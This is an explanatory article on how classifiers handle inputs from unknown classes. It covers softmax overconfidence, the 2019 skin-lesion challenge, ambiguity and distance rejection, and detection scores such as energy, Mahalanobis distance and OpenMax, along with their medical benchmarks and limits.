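# How AI systems should recognize and report inputs that fit none of their known categories

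## Why a classifier forces every input into a known category

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. An email filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, a bird app labels a photo with a species name, and a hospital system may sort scans by diagnosis. The people who build the system set the list, either by training it on labelled examples of each category or, with a language model, by writing the categories into its instructions. The categories on the list are the system's known classes. There are always other categories in the world, and these are its unknown classes.

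Most classifiers are built on the closed-set assumption that every input will belong to a known class. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing the unknown* that this assumption often fails in practice. When it does, the model puts members of unknown classes into known ones, often with high confidence. Open-set recognition is the harder task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. A related term, out-of-distribution, covers any input from a different source or population than the training data, whether or not its class is known. For example, a photo of an ordinary mole from an unfamiliar camera can be out-of-distribution even though "mole" is a known class.

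Genetics laboratories regularly find DNA variants that nobody can interpret yet, and they report them under a standard category. An ordinary classifier has no such category, because the last step of its arithmetic assigns every input to one of the categories it already knows.

### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that classifies things ends by computing one raw score for each known class. These scores are the logits, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes as the inputs to the function that produces the output probabilities. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a better match to that class. The usual function for turning logits into probabilities is softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

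probability of class i = exp(logit i) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

where K is the number of known classes. Suppose a network sorts photos of cutlery into forks, spoons and knives, and one photo gets the logits 4, 1 and 0.

| Known class | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| Spoon | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
| Knife | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |
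| Total | | 58.32 | 100% |

The classifier outputs "fork", at about 94%. Nothing in this calculation checks whether the photo shows any of the three known classes: fork, spoon or knife. Their shares must add up to 100% even if the photo shows a pair of chopsticks. The largest share is therefore always at least a third, and one class always has the highest share unless there is an exact tie.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Subtracting 10 from logits of 4, 1 and 0 gives −6, −9 and −10, but the probabilities stay the same. A photo that matches "fork" well and the other two labels badly therefore gets the same 94% for "fork" as a photo that matches all three very badly but "fork" slightly less so, even though their logits differ. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) make the same point in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. Softmax confidence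 ranks the available labels against each other, and ranking first is no evidence that the input belongs to that class.

### Why the confidence can be high

A forced label often comes with high confidence, which hides the error. If the chopsticks came out at 35%, 33% and 32%, anyone reading the output could see that something was off, and the label would do little harm. Training is part of the reason for the high confidence. Networks usually learn by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches one. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that this pushes the correct class towards the full share for every training example, including examples that look nothing like a typical member of any class. Ordinary training also contains no example whose right answer is "none of these". Barcina-Blanco and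 colleagues describe the resulting classifier as dividing the entire space of possible inputs among its known classes, including the empty regions where no training example fell.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for one very common family of networks. A ReLU network is made of simple units that output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. Almost any input, if scaled up far enough, enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance travelled, and the top probability gets as close to 100% as one likes. Doubling the cutlery logits to 8, 2 and 0, for example,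 already raises "fork" from 94% to 99.7%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training examples. They also proved that in an older design, the radial basis function network, scores shrink as an input moves away from the training examples, so each of the K classes ends up with a probability of about 1/K. So although softmax guarantees a label, the high confidence comes from the network that supplies the logits.

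For real images, the evidence has to come from experiments. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others it had never seen, using a simple rule that accepted an answer if the top probability cleared a cut-off. Among the unseen aircraft that got a top probability of at least 90%, the rule accepted 48.4% as known aircraft with ResNet50, an older image network, and 86.9% with DINOv2, a stronger one. DINOv2 also raised the share of known aircraft that were both named correctly and accepted from 10.1% to 49.5%, so better features made the system more competent but also more confidently wrong about unknown aircraft. The cut-off wasn't lax, since it rejected 47.5% of the known aircraft with DINOv2.

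In a similar test with 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, the rule let through 16.3% of all the unknown photos but 44.2% of those with a top probability of 90% or more. These benchmarks deliberately use unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones, so the figures would probably be better for more distinct objects, such as chopsticks among forks.

### The 2019 skin-lesion challenge

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which maintains a large public archive of skin images, ran a contest that deliberately tested this problem. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*.

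The organizers gave the contestants 25,331 training images from clinics in Vienna and Barcelona, taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that removes the glare from the skin's surface. Each image was labelled with one of eight diagnoses. Three were cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), and the others were moles, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. The test set of 8,238 images added a ninth group, "not trained", which had no training examples. This group consisted mainly of scars and inflammatory conditions such as eczema and psoriasis, with some infections, benign growths and normal variations in skin colour. Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, count 2,047 such images, about a quarter of the test set.

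The teams knew about the ninth group in advance, and recognizing it was part of the task. In the main, image-only part of the contest, 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms. For comparison, 18 dermatologists sorted images from the same test set in batches of 30, giving 2,460 ratings of 1,269 images. The table shows the share that the algorithms and the dermatologists got right for four of the nine groups.

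| Group | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms beat the dermatologists on five of the eight trained diagnoses and trailed by three to five points on benign keratosis, squamous cell carcinoma and vascular lesions. But they almost never recognized a condition they hadn't been trained on. The top 25 did slightly better on this "not trained" group, but their 11% average is what random guessing among nine options would give. The dermatologists' 26% was also low, although they were working from still pictures, which is not how they see patients.

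How the algorithms mislabelled these images matters more than their low score. On average, the top 25 labelled 47.1% of the images as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues think colour is the likely explanation, since basal cell carcinomas are pink and so are most of the lesions in the ninth group. Scars had the worst results, with 44% labelled as basal cell carcinoma. If a clinic had relied on such software to decide on biopsies, almost half of these patients might have had skin cut out because of a scar or a rash.

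The teams had tried to prevent this. The winners collected outside images of healthy skin, warts and cysts and trained a model on them. Other teams let their eight-class models assign an image to no class, or measured how evenly the probabilities were spread over the classes. The top algorithm still got only 1.6% of the ninth group right. The scoring may have contributed. The competition ranked entries by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each group, so a team that ignored the ninth group lost at most a ninth of the score.

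These are 2019 algorithms, and image networks have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to find out whether they have improved on the unknown images. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, used the same test set but left those images out, which kept 6,191 of the 8,238. Their system reached a balanced accuracy of 65.0%, against 63.6% for the 2019 winner, but they warn that the two numbers aren't properly comparable. The 2019 winner could easily be the more accurate of the two on the trained diagnoses. Its 63.6% is an average over nine groups, one of which added almost nothing, so its average over the eight trained diagnoses is about 71%.

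Ma and colleagues did keep the unknown images. Their system labels an image "unknown" when its top probability falls below 60%, and it classified 70.2% of the whole test set correctly. They give no separate score for the unknown images, so the overall figure doesn't show how well the system recognized them. The photo in the cutlery example would not be labeled "unknown", whatever it showed, because its top probability was 94%.

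### Reasons an input may fit no category

The images in the ninth group didn't fit because their conditions were missing from the list. Inputs can also fail to fit for other reasons, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. The cutlery sorter can illustrate most of these reasons.

- The input lies between two known classes. A spork is about as much a fork as it is a spoon, and a sharper photo won't change that.
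- The input belongs to an unknown class. Chopsticks are perfectly good cutlery that nobody put on the list. The remedy is a longer list.
- The input is too poor in quality to judge. Someone photographs the inside of a dark drawer and gets a grey blur. There may well be a fork in it, and a second photo would settle the matter.
- The input is outside the task. Someone uploads a picture of their electricity bill by mistake. Adding "electricity bill" to the list would be silly.
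- The question has no valid answer. Ask a language model to choose the day of the week on which 30 February falls, and all seven options are wrong. No eighth option with the right day exists either.

Softmax can give the same probabilities to an input that matches two classes well and an input that matches none. Suppose a spork gets the logits 4, 4 and 0 because it closely matches both fork and spoon. Softmax then gives fork and spoon just under 50% each. If an electricity bill gets −6, −6 and −10 because it matches nothing, its probabilities are exactly the same.

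### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Researchers in pattern recognition noticed this long before modern neural networks. In 1957 C. K. Chow proposed a rule under which a classifier declines to decide when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. The rule suits inputs like the spork, which fit several classes at once. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson added a second rule for inputs that fit none. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) describes this second rule as a threshold on the mixture density, which measures how densely the training examples from all classes combined surround the new input. The system declines to decide when almost no training examples lie nearby. Dubuisson and Masson called this distance rejection, as opposed to the ambiguity rejection of Chow's rule.

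The training examples can be drawn as three clusters of dots on a sheet of paper, one cluster per class. A classifier with no way to reject inputs draws borders between the clusters and extends them to the edges of the sheet, so every point on the paper belongs to some class. Chow's rule rejects points in the middle, where the three regions meet. Dubuisson and Masson's density rule also rejects points in the outer margins, far from all the dots. A point in the far corner of the fork region is nowhere near a border, so Chow's rule would accept it as a fork, and only the density rule would reject it.

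The two rules need different information. Probabilities that must sum to one are a poor basis for distance rejection, as the examples of the spork and the bill show. Le Capitaine and Frélicot find it easier to separate the two kinds of rejection with scores that don't have to sum to one, such as the distance from the input to a typical member of each class.

Later papers mostly use the term "novelty rejection", which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats as another name for distance rejection. The survey explains why the distinction between novelty and ambiguity matters to anyone fixing the system. If two classes overlap in the features the system measures, collecting more examples won't remove the ambiguity. Novelty comes from gaps in the training data. The training set may have missed a situation, a sensor may have broken, the world may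 have changed since the data was collected, or somebody may have built an input to fool the system. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in an especially simple way for a system with two classes. Its method tests each label separately against past examples, then rejects the input as ambiguous if both labels pass and as novel if neither does.

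The two old rules, ambiguity rejection and distance rejection, don't neatly cover all five reasons. Sporks call for ambiguity rejection, and chopsticks and electricity bills call for distance rejection. A blurred photo could call for either, depending on whether the blur has only removed the difference between a fork and a spoon or made the picture unlike anything in the training set. Both rules may miss the question about 30 February, since it reads like thousands of ordinary questions about dates. They can also miss an unknown class that looks enough like a known one, as the unseen aircraft did.

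A rejection rule also leaves open what the system should do after it declines to name a class. The system can abstain, which means withholding a prediction or answer; flag novelty, which means stating that the input appears to belong to an unknown class; or defer, which means passing the decision to a named person or another system. Given a photo of a scar, a skin-lesion program that abstains returns no diagnosis, one that flags novelty reports that the lesion seems to fit none of its eight diagnoses, and one that defers sends the photo to a particular dermatologist.

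## Turning a classifier's scores into a test for unknown inputs

Dubuisson and Masson's density rule rejects an input when almost no training examples lie near it. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way to measure the risk of labelling such inputs anyway, and gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition.

### Open-space risk

Open space is the part of the input space that lies far from every training example. A classifier has no good basis for naming a class there. Open-space risk is the share of a class's territory that lies in open space:

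open-space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. Because S is bounded, the two quantities are finite.

If the classifier labels 200 square centimetres of the sheet with three clusters of dots "fork", and only 20 of them lie close to the fork dots, the open-space risk is 180/200, or 0.9. If it instead drew a ring enclosing 25 square centimetres, including the same 20, the risk would fall to 5/25, or 0.2.

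A classifier that never recognized a fork would have no open-space risk, but it would be useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimizing the open-space risk plus the error on the training data, with the error weighted by a constant.

Scheirer and colleagues modified the support vector machine, an older classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. If such a classifier is trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on the dog side of the boundary a dog, however far away it is, even a raccoon. They added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only inputs between the two are labeled dogs. The region between them still extends forever in the other directions, so this reduces the problem without removing it.

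### Neighbouring tasks

Out-of-distribution detection overlaps heavily with open-set recognition, and *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often test both on the same image collections. The right answers can differ, though. If forks are a known category and chopsticks are not, an out-of-distribution detector should flag an infrared photo of a fork, while an open-set system should answer "fork". Both should flag a photo of chopsticks.

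Anomaly detection usually treats all the normal examples as one group and looks for outliers. The cutlery sorter, for example, would learn what cutlery looks like in general. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that merging the known classes discards the information that distinguishes them and gives poor results. They also distinguish open-set recognition from Chow's kind of rejection, which assumes that every input belongs to some known class.

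### A score and a threshold

Nearly all the tests below work on a classifier that somebody has already trained, and they follow the same steps.

1. Run the input through the network. Keep the logits and, for some scores, the features, which are the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits.
2. Turn these into a single score for how familiar or unusual the input is.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
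4. If the input passes, output the class with the highest logit. If it fails, output "unknown".

The threshold usually comes from known examples that the network didn't train on, because nobody has a representative sample of unknown inputs. A common choice is the value that 95% of those examples pass. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another popular choice, the lowest confidence that the classifier gives to any known example, which means a single unusual example can set the threshold.

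### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities:

maximum softmax probability = max(probability of class 1, …, probability of class K)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, 2016) proposed the classifier's highest class probability as a baseline, and researchers still compare new scores with it. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this probability is misleading as a measure of confidence. They hoped only that it would tend to be higher for known inputs than for unknown ones.

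The maximum logit score skips the softmax and uses the largest logit as it stands. The energy score uses all the logits:

energy = −log[exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

where log is the natural logarithm. Lower energy means a more familiar input. (The full formula also has a temperature, which users normally set to 1.)

The cutlery sorter shows how these three differ. Suppose a photo of a fork gets the logits 4, 1 and 0, and a photo of chopsticks gets −1, −4 and −5. The table also includes the spork and the electricity bill from earlier.

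| Photo | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4 | −4.07 |
| Chopsticks | −1, −4, −5 | 93.6% | −1 | +0.93 |
| Spork | 4, 4, 0 | 49.5% | 4 | −4.70 |
| Electricity bill | −6, −6, −10 | 49.5% | −6 | +5.30 |

A softmax threshold of 60% would reject the spork and accept the chopsticks. An energy threshold of 0 would accept the spork and reject both the chopsticks and the bill. The spork even gets a more familiar energy score than the fork, because it matches two classes well. The energy threshold therefore works as a distance rule, and catching sporks still requires a separate ambiguity rule.

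Softmax gives the fork and the chopsticks the same confidence because the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the top logit plus the energy. This is 4 − 4.07 for the fork and −1 + 0.93 for the chopsticks, which both come to −0.07. Lowering every logit by 5 raises the energy by 5, so the sum stays the same. Softmax confidence is thus the energy score with the overall level of the logits removed.

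*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Weitang Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the score, gives an example from a real network. An image from one of the network's classes and a photo of a house number, which belonged to none of them, got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Adding the same number to all the logits of a training example leaves the cross-entropy penalty unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't fix the level of the logits directly, and it isn't obvious that the level should carry any information. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the energy paper argues that ordinary training still tends to lower the energy of known examples. The size of this effect needs to be measured for each network.

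### Scores from distances

Other scores ignore the logits and ask how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures the distance to the average of each class, in units of how much the examples normally vary:

distance to class k = √[(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)]

where h is the input's feature list, μ_k is the average feature list of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. The usual version uses one such table for all the classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class.

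Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. Forks average 10 on both, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature and 4 on the second. A photo at (10, 18) is 8 units from the average, but forks vary a lot in that direction, so its Mahalanobis distance is 8/4 = 2. A photo at (14, 10) is only 4 units from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4/1 = 4, twice that of the first photo, because forks vary less in that direction. The second photo is therefore more unusual for a fork, even though it is closer to the average.

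This treats each class as a single oval cloud of points, which may be a poor description if, say, "spoon" covers both teaspoons and ladles. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape. It stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from the new input to the k-th closest one:

nearest-neighbour score = distance from h to its k-th nearest training example

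With k = 1, a single mislabelled photo of chopsticks in the training set would make all similar chopsticks look familiar, but a larger k protects against this. The method's drawback is that the system has to keep the training features and search through them for every input.

Text classifiers can use distances too. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the standard approach for tasks such as sorting requests to a chatbot. A language model turns the request into a vector, and the system compares its direction with that of a typical vector for each known kind of request. If even the best match falls below a threshold, the system rejects the request.

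### OpenMax

OpenMax combines logits and distances, and its output includes a probability for "unknown". Vaze and colleagues credit it as the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition.

1. For each known class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly. This gives a typical logit list for the class.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from their average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances.
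3. For a new input, use the curve to get a number F between 0 and 1 for how extreme its distance from the class is.
4. Multiply the class's logit by 1 − F, and move the part that this removes to a new "unknown" logit.
5. Apply softmax to the K + 1 logits. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is too low.

OpenMax normally adjusts several of the top classes, with less adjustment for the lower-ranked ones, but this example adjusts only the top one. A photo has a logit of 4 for "fork" and logits of 1 and 0 for two other classes, but its logits are so unlike those of a typical fork that F is 0.9. The fork logit shrinks to 0.4, and the other 3.6 goes to "unknown". Softmax on 0.4, 1, 0 and 3.6 gives "unknown" 87.5% and "fork" less than 4%. If F had been 0, the fork logit would have stayed at 4 and "fork" would have had by far the highest probability.

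### Measuring how well a score works

Erlygin and Zaytsev list three kinds of error that an open-set system can make: false acceptance (it accepts an unknown input), false rejection (it rejects a known input) and misidentification (it accepts a known input but gives it the wrong label). The two most common measures cover only acceptance and rejection.

AUROC is the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher unusualness score than a random known one. Suppose forks are a known category and chopsticks are not. Three photos of forks score 1, 2 and 5, and two photos of chopsticks score 4 and 6. The chopsticks score higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing scoring methods because it needs no threshold, but a working system needs one.

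In most of this literature, the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass. Lower is better, and a score that carried no information would get 95%. Some papers, including the pathology study below, instead count the unknown inputs as the ones to detect, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

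### Training with examples of the unknown

All of these scores can be added to a classifier that has already been trained. Another approach is to include inputs that belong to none of its classes in the training data, most obviously by giving the classifier an extra output called "other" for them. Geng and colleagues distinguish between outside classes for which the builders have examples and those about which they have no information. An "other" output learns from the first kind and has to generalize to the second, which it may fail to do. The winners of the 2019 skin-lesion contest found that extra training images of warts, cysts and healthy skin hardly helped their classifier recognize scars and eczema as "other".

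Outlier exposure keeps the original list of classes. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over those classes when given sample outliers, which are images from an unrelated collection. For the cutlery sorter, the target for every outlier would be a probability of one third each for fork, spoon and knife. If the network also spreads its probability evenly on new unknown inputs, the maximum softmax probability becomes a much better test for them.

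Energy training instead pushes the energies of known examples and outliers apart. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photos of plant diseases, describes the penalty that this adds to the usual cross-entropy:

extra penalty = max(0, E(known) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

E is the energy, and m_in and m_out are limits the builder chooses. With limits of −3 and 0, the fork at −4.07 and the chopsticks at +0.93 would add no penalty, because the fork is below m_in and the chopsticks are above m_out. An outlier at −2 would add a penalty of 4, and training would push its energy up. Unlike before, training now depends on the level of the logits.

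Some methods generate artificial outliers when no suitable collection of real ones exists. Zhao and colleagues note that these methods depend on assumptions about what unknown inputs look like, and that the generated outliers may not resemble real ones.

### Labels that stand for "something else"

Some newer models match images to text, so builders can add classes without retraining them. CLIP, the best-known of these models, was trained on pairs of images and captions. It turns an image into one vector and a phrase into another, and the similarity between the vectors works like a logit. Someone building a cutlery sorter only has to type "a photo of a fork" and the other labels.

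This makes it cheap to add labels for things outside the list. The phrase "something else" would probably be a weak label, since hardly any caption describes a photo that way. A method called NegLabel instead takes a large set of ordinary words from WordNet, an English dictionary database, that are unlike the known labels. It then computes what share of the total match goes to the known ones:

score = (sum over known labels) / (sum over known labels + sum over extra words)

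where each term is the exponential of a scaled similarity. A photo of chopsticks may match "fork" better than "spoon", but if "bamboo" is among the extra words, much of the share will go there and the score will drop.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Compared with a softmax score, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 everyday categories. But it raised FPR95 by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos in 100 categories, and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. The method is supposed to pick words that suit the known labels, but it picked nearly the same words each time, with an overlap of about 90%. Dictionary words cover the things that might turn up among everyday photos far better than those that might turn up among handwritten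 digits.

### Better classifiers and better tests

For some years, it seemed that improving classifiers' accuracy on known classes might partly solve the problem of detecting unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues found that accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones rose together, with a correlation of 0.95 across the small benchmarks that researchers then used. Across many kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for 1,000 unknown categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for 1,000 that didn't.

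They then improved a plain classifier with longer training, more varied images and other standard techniques, and used the maximum logit as its score. This classifier set new records on four of six benchmarks, ahead of methods designed to detect unknown inputs. They argued that a more accurate classifier tends to give probabilities that better match how often it is right, so low confidence becomes a better sign that an input fits no known category.

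Vaze and colleagues also criticized "openness", the usual measure of how hard a benchmark is, because it depends only on the number of classes. Geng and colleagues prefer the version 1 − √[2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes)]. By this formula, a cutlery sorter trained on three classes and tested on those three plus two new ones has an openness of 13%. The figure is the same whether the new classes are sporks and fish knives or giraffes and tractors, but Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes mattered much more than their number.

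Later comparisons have mostly undercut the claim that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 existing versions of one network design, ResNet-50, that had been trained on ImageNet in different ways. Each version was tested with eight sets of unknown images. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate classifiers tended to detect unknown images better, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, close to zero.

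The scores differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Some methods that did very well on the standard network lost much of their advantage when the network was trained with newer recipes, such as blending pairs of images. These recipes raise accuracy but also narrow the range of the features and the top logits, so known and unknown inputs overlap more. Most earlier studies varied both the network's design and its training, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

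Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether the scores were detecting unknown inputs or just difficult ones. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.91 when the known images were ones the network had classified correctly, but only 0.68 when they were ones it had got wrong. The nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.84. The softmax score was better at separating right answers from wrong ones among the known images, with 0.85 against 0.63. It is therefore a decent warning of a mistake, but it has trouble distinguishing difficult known images from unknown ones.

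For models that match images to text, choosing a score from a leaderboard looks even less safe. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven scores on 17 sets of known classes. Each score had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. When they changed only the underlying model, the best-performing score changed in 7 of 13 cases.

Their explanation uses the algebra above. A score can use the level of the best match, as the maximum logit does, or its sharpness (how far it stands out from the other matches), as softmax does. With 200 bird species as the known classes, level separated known from unknown almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of about 2% for the maximum logit against 23% for softmax. On ImageNet, sharpness worked better. They suggest requiring an input to look normal on all three of the original score, level and sharpness. This cut the average FPR95 of the softmax score from 42.6% to 30.5%,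 which still lets through almost a third of the unknown images.

### A wrapper for cancer slides

In June 2026 a team from Hong Kong and Vanderbilt University published TRUECAM in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. TRUECAM is software that wraps around an existing image model and controls its inputs and outputs. Its main task is to distinguish two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in scanned tissue slides.

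*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, describes TRUECAM in detail. TRUECAM changes the network so that distances between its features reflect real differences between images, which makes its probabilities vary with an input's distance from the training data. It cuts each slide into small tiles and discards the ambiguous ones, such as normal tissue that looks the same in both cancers. It also uses conformal prediction, which returns every label that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate. If both labels remain, the system abstains.

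To test the check for unknown inputs, the researchers mixed lung slides with 698 slides from 631 patients who had other cancers. The score was one minus the top probability, averaged over tiles, essentially the old softmax score on a better network. With Inception-v3, a widely used image network, the original version had an AUROC of 0.876. Changing the network raised it to 0.898, and discarding ambiguous tiles raised it to 0.949.

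Even with this strong result, the system had to wrongly flag 39% of the lung cases to catch 99% of the other cancers. The preprint also reports that, without any check, conformal prediction included the right label for only 47.8% of patients when half of them had other cancers, although it was supposed to do so for 95%. This is about what one would expect, because the right label for those with other cancers wasn't on the list.

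The unknown slides in this experiment came from other organs. A rare type of lung cancer would probably be harder to spot. The published version also includes tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers and on slides from a Hong Kong hospital, according to Vanderbilt Health, and a task with 46 classes, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026).

### A benchmark for rare seizures

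Epilepsy provides a harder medical test. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of brain activity from 206 people, cut into 11,296 15-second windows. Four seizure types with at least 12 patients each served as known classes, and four rarer types (absence, tonic, simple partial and myoclonic) as unknown ones.

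The researchers started with a model that had already learned from a large collection of brain recordings, and trained part of it further on the known types. They did this four times, leaving out a different known type each time. That gave them two kinds of unknown input, the rare types and the one they had left out. The known windows in the test came from patients the model hadn't seen in this further training. The table shows the average AUROC for the five scores explained above.

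| Score | Rare seizure types | Left-out common type |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Energy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Maximum logit | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Two newer scores that combine features and logits, GHOST and COSTARR, did no better. The gaps between the leading scores are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so their order means little. With a Mahalanobis score threshold that accepts only 10% of the rare seizure windows, just 26% of the known windows are both accepted and correctly classified.

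Part of the trouble is that the classifier named the known types correctly only 55% to 74% of the time. Another part is that the two largest known types, "focal non-specific" and "generalized non-specific", are labels doctors use when a recording shows no clear sign of anything more specific. The seizures in each class have so little in common that it is hard to recognize when another doesn't belong.

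Even these modest results may overstate how well the scores detect new types of seizure. All the patients with rare seizures were new to the model, so the scores could have reflected differences between patients instead. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues checked for this by comparing left-out seizures from new patients with left-out seizures from patients whose other seizures were in the training data. For generalized non-specific seizures, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.60 with new patients but 0.51, close to chance, with familiar ones.

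## Why these tests miss some unknown inputs

The seizure benchmark used a weak classifier, and a stronger one would probably have given better results. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that some errors would remain no matter how good the classifier became, because the scores don't measure whether an input belongs to an unknown class.

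1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its known classes apart. It has no reason to learn features that don't help with that.
2. Scores based on logits, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure how sure the classifier is about which known label to give.
3. Scores based on features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual an input's features are.
4. An input from an unknown class can get a confident label and ordinary features. An input from a known class can get an unsure label and unusual features.
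5. Some errors therefore remain whatever the formula or the threshold.

A sorter that only has to separate forks from spoons could do it by looking for tines. It might then label a garden rake a fork with high confidence.

The second step applies better to softmax than to the energy score or the maximum logit, which also depend on the overall level of the logits. But the network computes its logits from the features, so if a rake and a fork have the same features, they get the same value on each of these scores.

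### Missing features and misleading ones

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified about 95% of new photos from these classes. When they tested it on dogs, the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

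An even smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled clear photos of dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

These networks had only two or three classes to learn, so it isn't surprising that they lacked useful features. For networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated how well the features could separate known images from unknown ones at best. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both groups and tested it on images it hadn't seen. A real system couldn't do this, because it would need examples of the unknown classes in advance. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.9, they call the missing 0.1 irreducible error, since the features themselves don't separate the two groups. This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a more flexible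 one might do better.

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the unknown class in question. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions also required examples of the unknown images, and the 32 best directions for one set of unknown images made the test worse at detecting textures and photos of plants and animals.

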